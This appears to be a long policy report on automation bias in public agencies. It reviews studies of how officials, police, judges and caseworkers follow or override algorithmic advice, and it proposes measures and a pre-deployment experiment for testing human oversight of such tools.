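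The fault was probably also easier to catch than most errors. Screeners had the information from the call and could open the county's database, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to assess calls before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who joined after the launch would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of operators.

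There is a subtler problem with the recalculated scores. They drew on records as they stood later, and some of those records change as a case develops, such as who counts as the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation sometimes added information that raised the recalculated score, the screeners would look more perceptive than they were. The researchers think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did. A randomised trial would avoid the problem, but they considered it unethical to show wrong scores on real calls at random. (Researchers have since randomised whether a judge sees a pretrial risk score, which is a different thing from randomising whether the score is right.)

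### Face matches in London

Officers who check face matches have much less information. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched London's Metropolitan Police try out live facial recognition in 2018 and 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers judged whether each match was credible before they stopped anyone. Fussey and Murray could assess 42 matches from six deployments. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and the police stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 were the wrong person.

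The officers filtered out some errors, but even if every match they rejected was wrong, they let through 14 of 30 wrong matches. That is a poor result for a safeguard meant to catch false matches before an officer stops someone in the street.

It is less clear that automation bias was the cause. People find it hard to match unfamiliar faces, so an officer might look carefully at both pictures, reach her own view and still be wrong. She might also doubt the match and use a quick identity check to settle it. To separate these explanations, someone would have to show officers the same pairs of faces with and without the computer's suggestion. Fussey and Murray could not do that because they were observing live operations, and 22 stops is a small number.

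In the wrongful arrest in Detroit, officers failed to catch a false match at any point before the man was in custody. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. On that account, the shootdown was a catastrophic case of under-reliance. Because these are single cases, they don't show how often such errors happen or how the average police officer or crew behaves.

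### Judges and risk scores

It is often hard to tell whether a judge who departs from the tool is making a mistake. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for use in felony sentencing. The scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

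Part of the reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk partly because of their age. If the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, this is under-reliance, because the judges ignored useful information. But if a judge is lenient because she believes a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, she has understood the score and decided that something else matters more. The tool predicts reoffending and doesn't measure blame. A study that counts every departure from the score as an error would be assessing judges only on how well they predict reoffending, which is not what the law required them to decide.

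This study also tracked real courts over time without randomly assigning scores to cases, so other changes in Virginia's courts could have affected the results. It is good evidence that judges do not simply follow a risk score, but weaker evidence on whether they depart from it in the right cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues review several studies of pretrial tools. Some found no effect on the number of defendants in jail, and others found a smaller reduction than the sharp drop many people had expected, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the recommendations. In Kentucky, the gap in detention between Black and white defendants grew after judges began using risk scores. Alex Albright traced the increase to two patterns. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and judges in general were more likely to override a low or moderate rating when the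 defendant was Black.

In Maryland, people made mistakes in working out the sentences that the state's guidelines recommended, which provides rare evidence of how judges respond to recommendations that are definitely wrong. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly short for violent offences, but they discounted those that were mistakenly long. Because people made the errors, this is not automation bias in the strict sense. Still, the pattern is almost the reverse of the one in Allegheny County, where screeners compensated for scores that were too low and often accepted those that were too high. Officials in both places seem to have caught the errors that would have led to the outcome they wanted least.

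### Advice that fits what officials already believe

Selective adherence is officials' tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits their existing beliefs, including stereotypes. It differs from automation bias, which is a general deference to the tool. Officials who adhere selectively follow the advice when they would have leaned that way anyway, and they can then cite the tool as a respectable reason for the decision.

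Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in experiments in the Netherlands. They showed people a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 people, had the same result, but it also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between predictions from the algorithm and the expert.

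Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then ran a version of the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. However, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, had just been in the news. Civil servants who had read about it for months may have been unusually wary of both algorithms and ethnic stereotypes, so the result may not apply to civil servants in general.

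The comparison with a human expert also limits what the studies can show about automation bias. If participants had followed bad advice from both sources equally often, the studies would have found no difference. The experiments are therefore evidence that people do not defer to a machine *more* than to a person. An agency deciding whether to use a tool needs to know how often its staff will follow the tool when it is wrong, even if they would follow a wrong colleague just as often. The researchers thought it too early to dismiss concerns about automation bias, because officials might come to trust such tools more as they get used to them.

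Dutch police officers also seem to prefer advice that agrees with them. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), sent an online experiment to about 400 street-level officers, of whom 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios, giving 294 responses in total. Each scenario described a crime and asked the officer to help close off the area by going to one of two places. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the places. In one scenario, robbers had attacked a cash machine. Officers had told the researchers beforehand that such robbers nearly always flee by motorway in fast cars, so recommending the place near the motorway matched professional intuition and recommending the other went against it.

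Officers rated the trustworthiness of matching recommendations at about 5.3 on a seven-point scale. They rated contrary recommendations at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The difference between matching and contrary recommendations was statistically significant, but the effect of explanations was not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues write that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Their data support a weaker claim, because the average rating for contrary advice was still above the middle of the scale. Neither location in the experiment was the correct one, so the results cannot show whether officers who rejected the AI's advice avoided an error or made one. The results also do not show how much the advice changed officers' choices, because the researchers left the group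 that received no recommendation out of the analysis on the grounds that it did not bear on their hypotheses.

If officers like these do prefer advice that matches their own judgment, they would be decent at catching a tool's surprising mistakes but poor at catching familiar ones. Tools that learn from past police or welfare decisions are especially likely to make familiar mistakes, because people with the same habits of mind as the reviewer made those decisions. Selten and colleagues add that the preference also works against good tools, because a carefully corrected system would sometimes have to give counterintuitive advice, which officers are least inclined to take.

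### Cadets, the public and paid online workers

Several experiments cited as evidence about officials instead tested members of the public or online workers paid small sums per task, like the people who estimated dots for Biermann and colleagues. It would be useful to know how far these results apply to professionals.

The most direct comparison comes from the military. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. To compare them with a similar group from the public, they used the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university in an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

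Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way.

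In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 9% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Both figures probably understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. The 9% is a share of 1,592 trials, which is roughly the number of easy rounds in which the public got any AI advice, right or wrong. If the denominator does include rounds with correct advice, people followed wrong advice about twice as often as these figures suggest.

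Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, though they accept that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, before anyone received advice, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The groups also differed in sex (72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public), and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly. The comparison is therefore at least as much evidence that people who are good at a task resist bad advice as it is about training in AI.

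Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they heard that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when they heard that it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers see the cadets' behaviour as justified confidence, and in real life it often would be. In this experiment, however, the advice was just as likely to be wrong under either description. Staff could therefore scrutinise a tool less if their agency tells them it has passed a test.

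A broader survey suggests that the choice of participants has affected results across the field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Most of the nine used either online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts on tasks unlike their own work, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. A few studies tested experts on tasks close to their real jobs and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. All four studies that found none also used experts on their own kind of task.

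The exact tally deserves little weight. The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, and its list includes one study twice. It also counts how many studies found automation bias instead of pooling effect sizes, so a small study that missed a real effect would count as evidence against one. The general pattern is still plausible. Only 12 of the 41 papers that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed tested a system on the experts it was meant for, so a lot of confident advice about AI and professionals rests on studies of people other than the intended experts.

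### Why the results differ

The studies of officials differ in what participants could check and in whether the researchers could tell when advice was wrong.

| Study | Who took part | Could it show people following wrong advice? | What else they had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Call screeners on real calls | Yes, where the fault had changed the score | The call and the county's records |
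| Fussey and Murray | London police on real matches | Yes, for the people they stopped | The faces themselves |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Virginia judges on real sentences | No, only how sentences related to scores | The rest of the case |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Dutch citizens and civil servants | Partly, since other evidence contradicted the advice | That other evidence |
| Selten and colleagues | Dutch police in an online survey | No, because neither answer was correct | A short description and a map |
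| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets and the public | Yes | The shape of the aircraft |

Access to separate information is the most convincing explanation for the good result in Allegheny County. The screeners could form a picture of the family from the call and the records, and notice when the score did not fit it. A London officer checking a face match has only the faces, which the software has already compared. If she is no better than the software at comparing faces, her check adds little, however careful she is.

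Incentives probably matter too. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that online workers want to finish many tasks quickly, and that people with no motivation for a task tend to do the bare minimum. A caseworker who might have to explain a child's death at an inquiry has very different incentives. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study in which automation bias fell when people were socially accountable for their decisions. But accountability only helps if officials expect blame for following bad advice. If an agency requires a written justification or a supervisor's signature only when staff disagree with the tool, the safest course for an anxious official is to agree with it.

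Expertise seems to help, though less than the survey by Ziadeh and Knoche might suggest. Wrong advice still misled the doctors in the ChatGPT trial and the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study, although both groups were doing something close to their normal work. Participants in those studies may have received more wrong advice, or more persuasive wrong advice, than participants in the studies where experts did well. Knowledge of AI does not always protect people either. Kahn and colleagues describe the pattern of automation bias in the nine-country survey as similar to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate how much they have. A short introductory course could conceivably make staff more trusting.

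Researchers disagree about how the type of task affects automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues noticed that most research on automation bias concerned diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the correct answer, while most research on people rejecting algorithms concerned predictions about the future. Ziadeh and Knoche found that most of their studies showing automation bias involved predictions, and thought the extra difficulty of predicting might be the cause. Both patterns may reflect only which experiments researchers happened to run. Either way, an agency can't judge its risk by whether its tool diagnoses or predicts.

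The timing of the advice could also change the result. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and use it better when they form a view first. The cadets had to commit themselves before they got any advice, which may be one reason they so rarely switched. An official who opens a file with a red warning at the top sees the advice before forming a view, and so may rely on it more.

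Officials in different agencies can respond differently to similar tools. Selten and colleagues cite research by Albert Meijer and colleagues on predictive policing in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch officers treated their system as a "helping hand", whereas German officers found it harder to depart from their system's recommendations. Meijer and colleagues attributed the difference to administrative culture and existing ways of working.

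### What the disagreement means for a new tool

These studies weaken the claim that human oversight always fails. The Allegheny screeners are a counterexample, because they were ordinary officials working on live cases and they corrected many scores that were badly wrong. Green's presumption against oversight is still defensible as a rule about who has to produce the evidence, but it is too pessimistic as a prediction of what the evidence will show for a particular agency.

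The studies do not support the opposite assumption, that experienced professionals will notice when a tool goes wrong. Police in London had a formal duty to check each match and still stopped 14 people by mistake. Even in Allegheny County, screeners investigated most of the calls the tool flagged in error. Several of the more encouraging findings come from experiments that compared algorithms with human advisers, or that had no correct answer, so they could not have detected the most important failure here, which is officials following a tool when it is wrong.

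The research suggests that automation bias is more likely when officials see only what the tool has already processed, when they see its recommendation first, or when disagreeing takes extra work. These tendencies come from a handful of studies that differ in many ways at once, and nobody has shown that they predict how a given group of officials will behave, so agencies have good reason to test each tool with the people who will use it.

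The case for testing before deployment is particularly strong for tools based on language models. The tools in these studies produced a score, a match, a prediction or a choice between two options, and none summarized a case file. Allegheny's screeners seem to have done well largely because they could consult the call and the records as well as the score. A county that replaced those records with a summary and gave its screeners no time to open the originals would remove the condition that probably made oversight work in Allegheny.

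## What a test has to measure

An agency that tests its officials with a tool can learn very little about automation bias from the override rate alone. The override rate is the easiest number to collect, because software can log every departure from its advice.

### Why the override rate misleads

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Counsellors could accept or change the profile the software assigned. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the researcher Jędrzej Niklas cites early statistics showing that they changed it in just under 1 in 100 cases. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, gives a more exact figure from a 2015 report that Niklas co-wrote. Staff accepted 99.4% of the automatic profiles and overrode 6 in every 1,000.

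Counsellors accepted some of these profiles for reasons other than automation bias. Delobelle and colleagues note that counsellors accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong, and that the system recorded overrides. Niklas writes that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. According to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. Training a counsellor to be more sceptical would not help if she already spots wrong profiles and signs them anyway.

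*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier research focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected such pressures. The study attributes the way staff oversaw the Polish system to policy, organisation, professional standards and technology.

An override count can also miss disagreement. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that Polish staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the jobseeker's expectations. Counsellors entered the interview answers themselves, matching each jobseeker's replies to a list of options. A counsellor who chose a different option could change the profile before it appeared, and the software would have had no override to record.

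A high override rate can also be misleading. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones. When they did adjust recommendations with large errors, they tended to make smaller changes. Officials who behaved this way could override many recommendations while letting the worst mistakes through.

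The rate of agreement is 100% minus the rate of disagreement, so it has the same faults. It also credits the tool with decisions the official would have made without it. *Explain To Decide* (2023) makes this objection to two common measures, the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice they ignore. Neither shows whether a person judged the advice or just happened to agree with it.

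Asking officials how much they trust the tool is a poor substitute for measuring how much they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent studies, separates measures of the two, which can differ in practice. In an official evaluation in Poland, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, yet staff hardly ever changed a profile.

### A thousand cases

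A better test records an official's judgement before she sees the tool's advice, the advice itself, her final decision and the right answer. Suppose she has to decide whether each of 1,000 calls needs a home visit. The tool is right on 900 of them, and her first judgement is right on 800. Her mistakes are independent of the tool's, so her first judgement is right 80% of the time whether the tool is right or wrong.

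| | Her first judgement is right | Her first judgement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool is right (900)** | 720 cases. She stays right. | 180 cases. The advice corrects 126, and 54 stay wrong. |
| **The tool is wrong (100)** | 80 cases. She holds firm in 32 and gives way in 48. | 20 cases. The advice confirms her mistake. |

She ends up right in 720 + 126 + 32 = 878 cases, or 87.8%. That is better than the 80% she would manage alone but worse than the tool's 90%.

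Because these are yes-or-no decisions, she overrides the tool only when she disagrees with it at first and keeps her own answer. She does this in 86 cases, 54 where the tool is right and 32 where she is, so her override rate is 8.6%.

Another official could have exactly the same override rate and do much better. If 64 of his 86 overrides were correct, he would be right in 94.2% of cases. If only 6 were correct, the figure would be 82.6%. For yes-or-no decisions, the relation is simple:

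final accuracy = tool's accuracy + (correct overrides − wrong overrides) ÷ all cases

So an official improves on the tool only if more than half of her overrides are correct. In the example, 32 of 86 (37%) are correct. An agency that knows the override rate but not this share cannot tell whether its reviewers remove more errors than they add.

### Counting errors

The most direct measure of over-reliance is the commission error rate:

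commission error rate = wrong advice that the official follows ÷ all wrong advice

In the example, she follows wrong advice in 48 + 20 = 68 of 100 cases, so the rate is 68%. The test should divide by the cases with wrong advice, because dividing by all 1,000 cases would give only 6.8%, and that figure would fall further if the tool were more accurate, even if she checked it no better.

For a tool that raises alerts, the agency also needs the omission error rate:

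omission error rate = missed alerts on which the official also fails to act ÷ all missed alerts

A missed alert here is a case that needed action but got no alert. If a fraud tool misses 50 fraudulent claims and officials find 10 of them on their own, the omission error rate is 80%. Agencies seldom learn this rate from daily work, because hardly anyone opens the claims the tool did not flag.

The commission error rate overstates the harm that the tool does. In 20 of the 68 cases, the official had already made the same mistake, so the advice confirmed an error and did not cause one. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers look at the cases in which it contradicts the official's first judgement. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for this, which *Explain To Decide* sets out:

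relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements that right advice corrects ÷ wrong first judgements that meet right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements that the official keeps against wrong advice ÷ right first judgements that meet wrong advice

In the example, relative AI reliance is 126 ÷ 180 = 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 32 ÷ 80 = 0.40. A perfect reviewer would score 1 on both. A reviewer who always defers to the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never defers scores the reverse. The dermatologists kept their right answers in about 65% of the cases where a language model gave a wrong one, so their relative self-reliance was roughly 0.65.

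An agency should report the two ratios separately, because a change to the tool can improve one without affecting the other. Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. An average of the two ratios would have hidden that the explanations did not detectably help people resist bad advice.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same ratios and two simpler summaries. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which people adopt the advice. In the example, the official does so in 174 of 260 disagreements, or 67%. Accuracy on initial disagreements is the share of those cases in which the person's final decision is right. The official is right in 158 of the 260, or 61%, while the tool alone would have been right in 180, or 69%.

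All these measures need a first judgement, and asking for one may make people rely on the advice less. If officials will normally see the score first, the test could make them look more independent than they will be at work. An agency can avoid this by having comparable officials decide the same cases without the tool. It then cannot calculate the two ratios for individual decisions, but it can still compare accuracy and commission errors between the two groups.

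### When the advice is a number

Some tools give a figure, such as a 60% chance that a family will come back to the attention of the authorities. An official can move part of the way towards it, so counting overrides makes little sense. Researchers instead calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the official first estimates the risk at 40%, the tool estimates 80% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The formula does not work when her first estimate equals the advice, and gives erratic results when the two are very close.

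A test should show whether officials give good advice more weight than bad advice, so it should report the weight for each separately. A low weight is not in itself better than a high one. The test should also separate large errors from small ones, given the worrying pattern in the experiment that Oxford Law Blogs describes.

### Reluctance and discernment

An official may let wrong outputs through because she is reluctant to override anything, or because she cannot tell which outputs are wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can separate these two causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until she has enough evidence to step in.

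Here the signal is a wrong output. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that the official overrides, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right outputs that she overrides. Sensitivity is her ability to tell the two apart, and the response threshold is how much evidence she wants before she overrides:

sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

response threshold = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

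The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A positive threshold means the official is inclined to leave the output alone.

In the example, *H* is 32 ÷ 100 = 0.32 and *F* is 54 ÷ 900 = 0.06. That gives a sensitivity of 1.09 and a threshold of 1.01. If she had kept every first judgement, *H* would have been 0.80 and *F* 0.20, giving a sensitivity of 1.68 and a threshold of 0. Seeing the advice therefore made her more reluctant to disagree with the tool and worse at choosing when to do so. Her sensitivity fell because she gave way almost as often when she was right (60%) as when she was wrong (70%).

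Her accuracy still rose from 80% to 87.8%, because the tool is right nine times in ten and a reviewer who is cautious about overriding it makes far fewer needless overrides. Advising reviewers to override more is therefore dangerous. If she had kept all her first judgements, she would have caught 80 of the tool's errors instead of 32, but added 180 of her own instead of 54.

The formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong outputs follows normal curves with the same spread, which may not be true of case files. They also can't be used if officials override nothing, because z(0) has no finite value. With override rates like Poland's, the sensitivity estimate would depend on a handful of cases.

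Low sensitivity can have several causes. Gaube and colleagues list three things an overseer needs: access to the relevant information, the ability to notice it and the ability to interpret it correctly. Recording which documents officials open would help show which of these is missing. A caseworker who never looks at the police report is clearly following the tool instead of checking, but one who reads it and misses its importance may not be.

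### What a careful official could have known

An official can use good judgement and still follow wrong advice. If nothing in the file suggested that the tool was wrong, even an ideal reviewer would have followed it. Decision theory accounts for this by comparing officials' decisions with a benchmark, the best decisions anyone could make with the information available.

The official in the example disagreed with the tool in 260 cases and overrode it in 86 of them. She was right in 32 of those 86, which is only slightly better than chance. If she had chosen which 86 to override at random, she would have been right in about 26, and her final accuracy would have been 86.7%. If she had chosen as well as possible, she would have been right in 80, and her accuracy would have been 97.4%.

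How to interpret that gap depends on the files. If a careful reader could settle every disagreement from the documents, the best possible result would be 98%, since 20 cases would still be wrong because she and the tool made the same mistake. She overrode the tool 86 times when the ideal was 80, but the six extra overrides account for only 0.6 of the 10.2 points she lost. The other 9.6 came from overriding the wrong cases, so she needs to get better at telling good advice from bad.

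Now suppose that the files contain no further clues. The tool is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, so she would do best to defer to it every time, which would bring her to 90%. On this assumption, she lost 2.2 points by trusting the tool too little, even though she followed 68 wrong outputs.

Real files will fall somewhere in between. An agency could estimate where by giving the disputed cases to experienced staff with plenty of time and counting how many they can settle. Without a benchmark like this, it may blame officials for errors that nobody could have caught, or excuse obvious ones.

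Officials may trust the tool too little because they are overconfident in their own judgment. *Knowing About Knowing* measures overconfidence by asking people how many cases they think they got right and subtracting the number they actually got right. An official who believes she is right 95% of the time will see little reason to listen to a tool that is right 90% of the time.

### The official alone, the tool alone and the two together

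Joint performance matters most, and an agency has to compare it with the performance of the official alone and the tool alone. In the example, the official does 7.8 points better with the tool than without it, but 2.2 points worse than the tool alone.

As in the dermatology study, the net gain hides some harm. The advice corrected 126 mistakes but caused 48, so an agency should report both numbers.

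Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that oversight might achieve, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy, at its fullest, means that the person and the system together do better than either alone. The official in the example detects some errors but falls short of synergy.

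She would need a relative self-reliance of 0.675, up from 0.40, just to match the tool, assuming that right advice still corrected 70% of her mistakes and that her mistakes were independent of the tool's. But hard cases are often hard for both. The more the mistakes overlap, the fewer errors a reviewer can catch by keeping to her own view.

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, which few agencies would want. A test should count missed cases and needless actions separately. The agency can then combine them:

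total harm = missed cases × harm of a missed case + needless actions × harm of a needless action

How much weight to give each type of error is a policy judgement, and the agency should make it before seeing the results. The weights can change how an official's behaviour is judged. The Allegheny screeners' willingness to accept inflated scores looks careless if all errors count equally, but much more sensible if a missed case of abuse counts ten times as much as a needless visit.

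Agencies have no single standard set of measures to adopt. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* identifies three common ways researchers think about reliance, and clear gaps in how studies of practical applications measure it. A reasonable minimum would be to measure joint performance with both baselines, the commission error rate and, where officials decide before seeing the advice, Schemmer's two ratios.

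### When nobody knows the right answer

Almost every formula so far requires the agency to know which decisions were right. That is easy in a test on face matching, but much harder when an official has to decide whether a child would be safer in care or whether a jobseeker deserves a place on a course.

Later outcomes are the obvious substitute. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) shows their value and their limits. The Swedish employment service uses an algorithm to predict which jobseekers will find work without help. Caseworkers see its recommendation and decide who joins a support programme. Rambjer analysed about 130,000 decisions by 892 caseworkers to find out whether their discretion helped.

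An official's decision affects which outcomes anyone can observe. If a caseworker sends someone on a programme, nobody learns whether that person would have found a job without it. Similarly, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it arises whenever a decision changes what happens next.

Rambjer avoided this problem by using the booking system, which assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random. Different caseworkers therefore saw similar people, but some sent many more of them on programmes than others did. Rambjer used this variation to estimate what share of the people left to search alone would have found work if caseworkers had strictly followed the algorithm. That share was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' actual decisions, and only about one caseworker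 in five did better than the algorithm.

The service wants to help both the people most at risk of long unemployment and those who would benefit most from help, and these may be different people. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the caseworkers were bad at their jobs. They had to record a reason for some departures from the algorithm. When the reason was that the person had good job prospects, the caseworkers' choices were better than random, so Rambjer thinks other aims explain much of the gap. But the departures also seem to have lowered employment overall, so the caseworkers were not simply trading one of the service's goals for the other.

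Recording officials' reasons is therefore useful in a test too, although they may write down whatever sounds most acceptable. Outcome records also need checking. When the Swedish service examined case files by hand, it found that 20–25% mentioned a job or a course of study that staff had never entered in the register. An official's good prediction could therefore have been counted as a mistake.

Outcomes may also take years to appear. An agency that wants an answer before deployment can use closed cases whose outcomes it knows, or ask a panel of experts to decide what the official should have done. The experts should work separately and should not see the tool's output, or their answers may contain the same automation bias that the test is meant to find. If they disagree about a case, the agency should not force a single answer. It can accept any decision that a reasonable share of the panel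 supports and count only the rest as errors. This standard is lenient, but a decision that fails it is probably a real mistake. A panel of senior staff may share the prejudices of the officials it is assessing, and agreement within the panel would not reveal this.

For some tools, the right output is a political question. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* examines how the Polish system gave people points for being far from employment. It added 4 points if someone had registered mainly to get health insurance, 7 if they thought the job centre should find them work and 1 if they were a woman. More than 59 points put a person in the third profile, which in practice excluded them from most help. A test could have shown whether counsellors noticed when the software added up the points wrongly, but not whether wanting health insurance makes someone less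 employable, a view that civil servants had built into the questionnaire.

Where an agency cannot agree on any right answer, it can still measure influence. It shows comparable officials the same file with opposite recommendations and compares their decisions:

influence = share who approve when the tool recommends approval − share who approve when it recommends refusal

If 75% approve in the first case and 35% in the second, the influence is 40 percentage points. This shows how much the outcome depends on the tool rather than the file, but it does not prove that anyone made a mistake. That dependence matters when the law requires an official to exercise her own discretion.

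### Summaries and drafts

A summary usually recommends nothing, so officials have nothing to override. The errors to look for are facts that the summary leaves out, distorts or invents. Experts can read the full file beforehand and list the facts that ought to affect the decision. The agency then calculates a recovery rate:

recovery rate = important omitted facts that the official finds ÷ important facts that the summary omits

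If summaries leave out 40 important facts across a set of cases and officials find 10 of them in the original files, the recovery rate is 25%. Invented or distorted facts need a separate count, because an official may notice a strange claim in a summary much more easily than a missing fact.

The agency should also compare decisions made from the summary with those of officials who read the whole file. An omitted fact may not matter, and a summary that includes every fact on the list can still change decisions by putting the most damaging details first. The comparison shows whether the summary changes decisions, but a panel would still have to judge whether the changes are improvements, because officials who read the whole file also make mistakes. Drafted letters and decisions are simpler to test because the agency can count the false statements that remain after the official edits them.

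### Results for different groups

Good overall figures can hide poor protection for some of the people affected. Suppose that the 100 wrong outputs in the example concern 50 migrants and 50 people born in the country. The official catches 26 of the errors about people born in the country but only 6 of those about migrants. Her overall hit rate is 32%, but it is 52% for people born in the country and 12% for migrants.

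An agency should therefore calculate the main measures separately for each group and for each direction of error, since a score that is wrongly harsh does different damage from one that is wrongly lenient. This also makes it possible to measure selective adherence:

selective adherence gap = share of wrongly harsh advice followed for group A − share followed for group B

An official who follows all harsh advice without thinking has a gap of zero, although her automation bias is severe. A large gap suggests that an official believes the tool more readily when it confirms a stereotype. The agency should calculate the same gap for lenient advice, because prejudice can also make officials reject good news about someone, as it may have done among the judges in Kentucky. The comparison is fair only if the errors are about equally easy to spot in both groups.

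Officials might fail to correct a biased tool even when they have the opportunity. The EDPS describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The researchers did not find that participants followed the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

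Swedish caseworkers did counteract an algorithm's bias. Rambjer found that the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, compared with people born in Sweden. Caseworkers narrowed the difference by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers on programmes. Employment among the Swedish-born then fell, while employment among immigrants did not change. A test that measured only how equally programmes were allocated would have shown an improvement, so an agency needs to measure what happens to each group as well as how officials treat it.

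Averages across officials can mislead in the same way. If half of them catch nearly every error and the rest catch almost none, the result for a family depends on which official handles its case. The agency should report the spread between officials, although each official will see too few wrong outputs for a precise individual score. Splitting the results by group also leaves fewer errors in each group, so the agency has to decide which groups to compare before it chooses the cases.

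## How to run an experiment before deployment

An agency can get most of these measures from an experiment on closed cases. Half of the officials use the tool and half work without it, and researchers deliberately make some of the tool's outputs wrong. With realistic numbers, this takes about 60 officials for four working days each.

### Setting up the test

Suppose Molly's borough wants to test the software that rates calls about children. It first has to define what she decides, what she can consult and what counts as a wrong decision. She decides whether to send someone to visit the family, and she can consult the notes from the call, the family's earlier records and the rating. The test should also follow the borough's rules for disagreeing with a rating. If Molly would need a supervisor's signature to do that at work, she should need one in the test.

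The borough then draws a random sample of closed cases, preferably ones that arrived after the developer finished training the tool. Tools tend to do better on cases they were trained on, so older cases could make the software look more accurate than it will be in use. Somebody also has to remove anything added to the file after the original decision, because a note about a later hospital admission would reveal the answer. No official should get a case she once handled.

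A random sample of an accurate tool's output will contain few errors, so the researchers plant some by changing the output and leaving the case file alone. They might give a low risk score to a call that describes three weeks of bruising, or delete the bruises from a language model's summary while leaving them in the original notes. They should plant harsh errors as well as lenient ones, since the Allegheny screeners were much better at spotting scores that were too low.

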